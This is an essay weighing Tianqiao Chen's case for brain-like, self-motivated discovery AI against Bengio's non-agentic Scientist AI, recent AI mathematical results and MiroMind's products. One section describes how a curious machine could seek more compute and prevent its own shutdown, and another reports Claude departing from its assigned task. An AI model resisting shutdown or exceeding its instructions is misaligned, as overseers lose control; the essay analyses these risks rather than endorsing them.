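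The five capabilities are also not sufficient for discovery. Chen himself says the human body has barely changed since *Homo sapiens* appeared, so people presumably had all five long before anyone explained the orbits of the planets. That explanation also depended heavily on writing, mathematics and telescopes.

To test whether a capability is a cause or an effect, researchers could train pairs of models at several sizes, using the same data and computing power for both models in a pair but building long-term memory into only one. All the models would then receive unexplained measurements from a simulated world and have to propose laws and predict new cases. If the models without built-in memory caught up at larger sizes, discovery in that world would not require building memory in first. If the gap stayed the same or widened, that would be some evidence for Chen's view. His planned benchmark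 could help score the results, but high scores for both memory and discovery wouldn't show that one had produced the other.

Chen's theory is least consistent about curiosity. He expects that metacognition will arise naturally when long-term memory and causal reasoning meet in the world model, and that curiosity will be "spontaneously generated". Yet in the same speech he counts all five capabilities as causes that people must actively construct. Spontaneous curiosity is also the kind of emergence he doubts in scaling, and there is less evidence for it, since researchers have measured new abilities in larger models. Chen could say that the right components are a more plausible source of curiosity than size alone, but he would still need to explain how a system that can work out what would happen becomes curious.

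### A machine with its own motives

If curiosity did arise by itself, nobody would have chosen what the machine was curious about, or what it would sacrifice for an answer. A machine whose goal was to explain Mercury's orbit would have a reason to get more telescope time and computing power, and to prevent a shutdown before it had finished. It could come into conflict with people over these aims without disliking them. Safety researchers call such aims instrumental goals, because they help with almost any final goal.

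Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts: intelligence, goal-directedness (preferring one outcome to another) and affordances (the range of things a system can do in the world). They argue that losing control of AI takes all three, so removing any one prevents most of the danger. Chen's machine would have all three, since he wants it to learn, to have its own drive and to interact with the world. Bengio and colleagues also warn that an agent would keep its goals and its awareness of its situation in a persistent internal state. For safety, they exclude continuous activity and long-term memory, which Chen says make a machine "alive", from their design.

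In the speech, Chen does not discuss how people would control such a machine. In his education essay for Tanka, he says that people must bear the consequences of AI's actions because "we cannot imagine any way to reward or punish a machine". That would no longer be true of a machine with wishes, because people could reward or punish it by granting or refusing them. A Beijing institute also treats motives as something to design. According to an AI-generated digest from Caixin Global (2026), it has proposed an architecture that makes values part of an autonomous agent.

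### Discovery without wanting anything

Bengio and colleagues call their own proposal Scientist AI. Its world model proposes causal theories to explain a body of data and gives each one a probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, with more weight on the more probable ones. The probabilities follow Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(data | theory) × P(theory)

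P(data | theory) measures how well the theory predicted the data. P(theory) halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so shorter theories get higher values. If two theories predict Mercury's orbit equally well and one is ten bits longer, the longer one ends up with 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, of the other's probability. Bengio and colleagues use the same arithmetic as a safety argument, since a theory with a hidden agenda would need extra bits.

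Such a machine could choose experiments without wanting anything. Suppose it assigns a 50% probability to each of two explanations of Mercury's drift, an unseen planet and general relativity. Measuring Jupiter's position again would be almost useless, because both explanations predict nearly the same result. Measuring the bending of starlight that passes close to the Sun would be more informative, because general relativity predicts about twice as much bending as a calculation based on Newton's law. A measurement that settled the question would remove one bit of uncertainty, the maximum for a choice between two possibilities. Watching static on a television would remove none, because neither explanation predicts it better than the other. The machine would favour experiments expected to remove a lot of uncertainty, people would carry them out, and the results would be added to its data.

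In principle, this machine would build theories, make falsifiable predictions and correct itself against the world. It would also pose problems in a limited sense, by finding where its theories disagree, though people would choose the field. If it works, discovery doesn't need intrinsic motivation, but there is considerable doubt that it will. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that researchers had tried the methods only on small theories in particular fields, and that the search could always miss a better theory.

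The later work concentrates on safety. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require a training process that never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions. If it forecast a run on a bank and the forecast helped to cause one, training would give it no credit for that. The training data also distinguish "someone wrote X" from "X is true", so that the machine treats people's goals as something to explain and doesn't adopt them. Under stated assumptions, they prove this bound:

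P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors found at any level of training error before training begins. C limits how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. These figures are only illustrative, since the paper argues that R and C are small but doesn't measure them. It also lists requirements for the step that separates claims from facts but gives no finished algorithm. Every part of Chen's plan lacks a finished algorithm too, but Bengio and colleagues state their assumptions precisely enough for critics to challenge each one.

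A Scientist AI would also be easy to turn into an agent. Bengio and colleagues say someone could do this by feeding its answers and new observations back into the next question, much as an agent program does with a language model. The 2026 proof doesn't cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built this way, so *AI Safety* (2026) treats the predictor as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

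*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls Bengio's Scientist AI an "architectural" bet on directing growing ability toward explanation rather than open-ended agency. In that sense Bengio also follows a structure path, but he leaves out the motives that Chen wants AI to have.

### Would structure open the black box?

Chen comes closest to a reply in his speech when he claims that structure will gradually make the "black box" of intelligence interpretable, which would help people and machines work together. If people could see what a curious machine was pursuing, they would have a better chance of stopping it in time.

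Scientist AI gives this some support. Each part of a compact causal theory links a few variables, and a person can read and question the parts one at a time. Bengio and colleagues expect a machine that favours short theories to produce readable ones, but they don't expect the inference machine itself to be readable. They compare it to a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but judges how it moves by an intuition she can't put into words.

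This kind of readability comes from writing theories down, which a machine could do without resembling a brain. The brain has all five capabilities, yet neuroscientists still can't read a person's theory of gravity from her neurons. A more brainlike memory may also be harder to inspect. Anyone with access can read an agent's stored notes, but a lesson absorbed into the weights, which is closer to how the brain learns, may be scattered across billions of numbers. An engineer who wanted people to be able to inspect the machine would have a good reason to store its memories as notes.

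## What AI has discovered so far, and what Chen's companies have built

Within a year of Chen's October 2025 speech, systems built on language models had settled questions that specialists had worked on for decades. The table applies his four tests to a proof about fluids, a faster algorithm and an improved protein.

| | Navier–Stokes equations | 3SUM and shortest paths | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
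| Who posed the problem? | Mathematicians; OpenAI's staff assigned it | Computer scientists; the AI turned to it during another task | Probably the laboratory that used the system |
| Does the result explain anything? | Yes, how a fluid's speed can grow without limit | Yes, how to beat a supposed limit | Little so far |
| How did people check it? | Proof-checking software | Two experts, then proof-checking software | Laboratory experiments |
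| Did the system revise its ideas? | Yes, with people passing ideas between groups of agents | Yes, with no human input | Apparently, over two rounds |

### A fluid, a list of numbers and a protein

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. Mathematicians had long wondered whether these equations allow a smoothly moving fluid to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that they do, even if the fluid starts at rest and the force pushing it is smooth.

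OpenAI's staff chose the problem after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems. They asked some groups of AI agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and other groups to prove that it doesn't. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution as a starting point. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. The system corrected itself, but people directed much of its work.

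It also built on a human method, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up, but this made the outside force too rough for the prize rules. The missing step was to keep the force smooth.

Besides answering the question, the proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches while enormous terms in the equations almost cancel. No observation of water could refute the proof, because the equations ignore the molecules that make up real fluids. A single false step would invalidate it, but a check in the proof-checking language Lean found none. People still had to confirm that the statement checked in Lean was the one mathematicians had asked about.

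The algorithm is stronger evidence against Chen's view. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The standard method for finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. After decades without a real improvement, researchers hypothesized that neither exponent could be lowered, and used this hypothesis as evidence that many other problems were hard too.

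Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both hypotheses in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, using an algorithm that Anthropic's model Claude had discovered. The algorithm lowers the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995. For 3SUM on a million numbers, the lower exponent would save about 1% of the steps, but the algorithm's fixed overhead is so large that it would be slower overall. The result still matters because the exponents were not supposed to go below 2 and 3.

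Earlier researchers had shown how to turn both problems into a question about matrices. Multiplying a tall, thin matrix with N rows and D columns by a wide one with D rows and N columns gives N² entries, of which only about N²/√D are needed. Computing each needed entry separately takes D multiplications, or about N²√D altogether. Computing the whole product takes at least N² steps, because it has N² entries. Claude started from a 1982 method that splits the matrices into blocks and repeats the process on the pieces, and it skipped every branch that led only to unneeded entries. When D is small enough relative to N, this takes about N²/D^0.063 steps, slightly fewer than the number of entries in the full product.

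Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other matrix identities and failed. A system that only repeated the common opinion in its training text would have described the problem as hard.

Chan, Itakura and colleagues soon found a different algorithm for 3SUM and extended it to sums of five, seven or any other odd number of terms, in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k* (2026). Alman and Vassilevska Williams had not managed to go beyond three. Chan's team took a different approach, so they may have been helped partly by the news that the limit could be beaten.

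There is much less evidence for the protein. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented a research platform called Shusheng Duanyan in July 2026. It proposes experiments, runs them on laboratory equipment and returns the results to the model. 光明网's *周伯文WAIC主旨演讲* (2026) ("Zhou Bowen's keynote at WAIC", the World Artificial Intelligence Conference) describes a group at Tsinghua University using it for directed evolution, in which researchers make variants of a protein, measure them and build on the best. After two rounds, the group had a variant that worked 77% better than the best one previously reported in *Nature* and 50 times better than the natural protein.

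The news report doesn't name the protein or the function that improved, and it doesn't separate the model's contribution from the scientists'. The key mutations were in a region that biologists had considered non-functional, which is a good clue but not yet a theory. To pass Chen's test, the system would have to explain why the region matters and predict what another mutation there would do.

### When an AI changed the question

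Claude refuted the 3SUM hypothesis without being asked to. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic employee had an internal model working on open problems in the theory of cryptography. Claude's task was to verify and improve some constructions that rely on a certain graph problem being hard. Instead, it found a faster way to solve the graph problem, first for typical cases and then for the worst ones. The session produced 16 million tokens with no human input.

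Earlier, in August, Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, then still unproved, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026). The hypothesis is that one line contains all the interesting zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Claude didn't prove it, but Anthropic reported that the model raised the share of these zeros known to lie on that line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one.

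These cases come closest to what Chen wants, but they fall short of it. Claude departed from its instructions both times, but each time it reached a question that specialists already knew well, so neither question was new in the way that the odd marks on Bell Burnell's telescope chart were. Attacking an assumption is also a fairly natural way to check a construction that depends on it. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a survey published in December, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect human researchers to remain central to framing problems.

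These results undermine only part of Chen's contrast. Systems built on language models have produced new knowledge, some of which contradicted what experts believed. But these systems do more than imitate, because they were trained on tasks with checkable results and, in OpenAI's case, also relied on tools and teamwork. Chen's term "generative AI" therefore describes them poorly, and his complaint applies best to purely imitative models, which leading laboratories no longer use on their own for research.

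### Sutton's simpler test

Richard Sutton made a different distinction in a June 2026 speech, summarised in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He argued that discovery requires a system to produce different options (variation), test them (evaluation) and keep what works (selective retention). In his view, ordinary generative AI produces variation but can't evaluate which of its new ideas are good, so it loses them.

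Sutton's argument is narrower than Chen's and easier to defend. He considers AlphaFold, AlphaGo and the programming agent Claude Code capable of true discovery because each has some way of evaluating its attempts. Chen counts systems that find new molecules and structures as searchers. Sutton's standard does not depend on who posed the problem, and the Navier–Stokes agents easily meet it because their groups tried different approaches and kept the best ideas.

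But a model trained only by imitation might still be able to evaluate some of its own ideas, because scientists write down their checks as well as their conclusions, and the model could learn to imitate the checking. The 3SUM session gives this objection some support. The Lean proof came only after Alman and Vassilevska Williams had finished their paper, so Claude must have had some other way of recognising a promising approach. The session doesn't settle the matter, because Claude's training goes well beyond imitation. Testing the objection would require a model trained on human text alone, with plenty of time to work and no outside checker.

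Sutton's test also leaves open where evaluation comes from when nobody has a checker, the problem Chen took up in his November 2026 speech.

### Research without an answer key

Zhou Bowen had raised the same problem in his July speech. AI's success rate in programming had risen from under 5% to over 88% in eighteen months, he said, while leading models had stayed at about 3% on a test of complete scientific research projects. He attributed the gap to feedback, which is quick and clear in programming but slow in science, where most experiments fail. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan likewise see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

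Zhou's 3% figure referred to a benchmark from the Allen Institute, and it matches a result on E2E-Bench-Hard, part of the institute's *AstaBench* (2025). An agent has to plan a study in AI research, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and write a report. Each task has a checklist of steps, and the usual score is the average share completed. The best early agents completed up to about 70% of the steps, but they finished every step in only 3% of the tasks.

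Small failures add up quickly on such a measure. An agent with a 70% chance of completing each item would complete every item in a 13-item task about 1% of the time (0.7¹³). At 82% per item, it would do so about 8% of the time.

By September 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues had reported an average score of 81.6% for their Zhejiang University system in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026), compared with 65.5% for the next entry on the leaderboard. The system completed every item in 4 of 40 tasks (10%). The items it most often missed were repeated runs and the statistics that depend on them.

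Even a perfect score would be weak evidence of discovery in Chen's sense, because the benchmark supplies the hypothesis, the variables and the groups to compare, and its scoring ignores whether the findings are new. It mainly measures whether an agent does all the work it was given. The scoring is also lenient, since a model told to invent its results gets about 25%. Zhou is right that AI struggles with whole research projects, but this benchmark can't show that it lacks the imagination to do them. The survey of scientists by Bao and colleagues is better evidence for that.

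### MiroMind's forecasts and web searches

Chen's companies have mostly worked on forecasting, web research and memory. MiroMind, which he founded with the Tsinghua professor Dai Jifeng in 2025, makes an agent program called MiroFlow and a family of models called MiroThinker.

In September 2025, MiroFlow came first for two weeks in a row on FutureX, a forecasting benchmark from ByteDance and three universities. The answers to its questions become known only in the following week, so a model can't have memorised them. *Tianqiao Chen's MiroMind Tops Global AI Predictive Benchmark* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that the winning version ran on GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, a competitor of Chen's company. MiroFlow also placed in the top five with MiroThinker. Chen spoke about what language models lack a month after the win. Pandaily's *Chen Tianqiao's MiroMind Touts "Top-Tier" Predictive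 AI Model* (2025) noted that independent replication was still to come.

In one case, MiroFlow successfully predicted which men would hold fourth to sixth place in the tennis rankings. It looked up the current top ten, worked out which points would expire, added recent results and went through six possible outcomes of unfinished matches. The work was careful, and anyone could check the answer a few days later. But someone else asked the question, and the ranking rules were public, so MiroFlow didn't have to find them. By Chen's definition, it only made a falsifiable prediction.

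MiroThinker 1.5 followed in January 2026, in versions with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. Sun (2026), in *30B-Parameter MiroThinker 1.5 Unveiled, Challenging the 'Bigger is Better' Mantra*, reports that the smaller version beat the trillion-parameter Kimi-K2-Thinking on the Chinese version of BrowseComp at a twentieth of the cost. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find published facts that are hard to locate on the web, so even an agent with a perfect score would have found only what was already known.

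The result supports Chen's view that model size isn't all that matters, but it gives less support to his structure path. MiroMind attributes the gain to "interactive scaling", which means training a model to search, check and revise many more times before it answers. The MiroMind team's *MiroThinker* (2025) found that performance improves predictably as the number and depth of these interactions grow, much as it does with model size. This is another scaling law, based on interaction instead of size, and it doesn't require anything that resembles a brain.

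The company has also loosened the definition. When it announced three new scientists in March 2026, MiroMind described its goal as "Discoverable Intelligence", AI that "makes predictions and explores new concepts". Yet on its Olympus Lab page, MiroMind says that true discovery means understanding principles rather than predicting results. Forecasting the Super Bowl, one of the uses MiroMind suggested for version 1.5, fits only the first description.

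### Three hundred steps

Chen answers that these products are first steps towards AI that can reason reliably over 300 steps. He might start there because small error rates add up over long chains of reasoning. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time has only about a 5% chance of completing 300 steps without an error. To have a 90% chance, it must average no more than about one error in 2,800 steps.

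Checking helps a lot. If a verifier caught 95% of the errors and the system corrected them, the error rate would fall from 1% to 0.05% per step, and the chance of a clean run would rise to about 86%. In March 2026, MiroMind introduced a system that checks both individual steps and the whole chain of reasoning. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) describes the system and reports leading results in deep web research and strong results in specialised fields.

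This is a sensible thing to build, because a scientific argument can easily run to 300 steps. But a reliable reasoner still needs a question worth asking. The verifier also has limits. When MiroMind announced its app, it said it wanted "formally verifiable" outputs. That is possible for a proof, using Lean, but not for a forecast of next week's share prices.

### Memory, medallists and paying customers

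EverMind's memory system addresses one of the five capabilities more directly, though remembering past work isn't discovery either. Apodex does aim at discovery, but the experiments Chen described in November 2026 were about repairing software.

Olympus Lab, in Boston, has the purest version of the mission. It hires only Olympiad medallists and tells them to pose "the question no one has asked". But its pay scheme awards researchers points only when MiroMind or Apodex adopts their work in its core systems, so a wonderful question with no use in a product would earn none. The points multiply once the market validates the technology.

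MiroMind's customers are also outside scientific research. By April 2026, the company was close to meaningful revenue from asset managers and energy infrastructure firms, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese billionaire overhauls AI startup after warning on Manus*. Chen had put $100 million into MiroMind by then, which Bloomberg describes as part of a $2 billion commitment by Shanda to "discoverable AI". That commitment is larger than the computing pledge in Chen's speech. Dai had already left after a dispute over whether MiroMind had tried to make him move abroad. Chen denied that it had.

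In the same speech, Chen promised a public benchmark for his five capabilities, the STI Benchmark. It could have settled some of these doubts by letting outside researchers compare his systems with the language models he criticises, but there is no clear evidence that anyone has released it. The posts MiroMind listed on its website in May 2026 include its FutureX win, the text of Chen's announcement and several new models, but not the benchmark. MiroMind's published scores come from tests that other people designed for other purposes.
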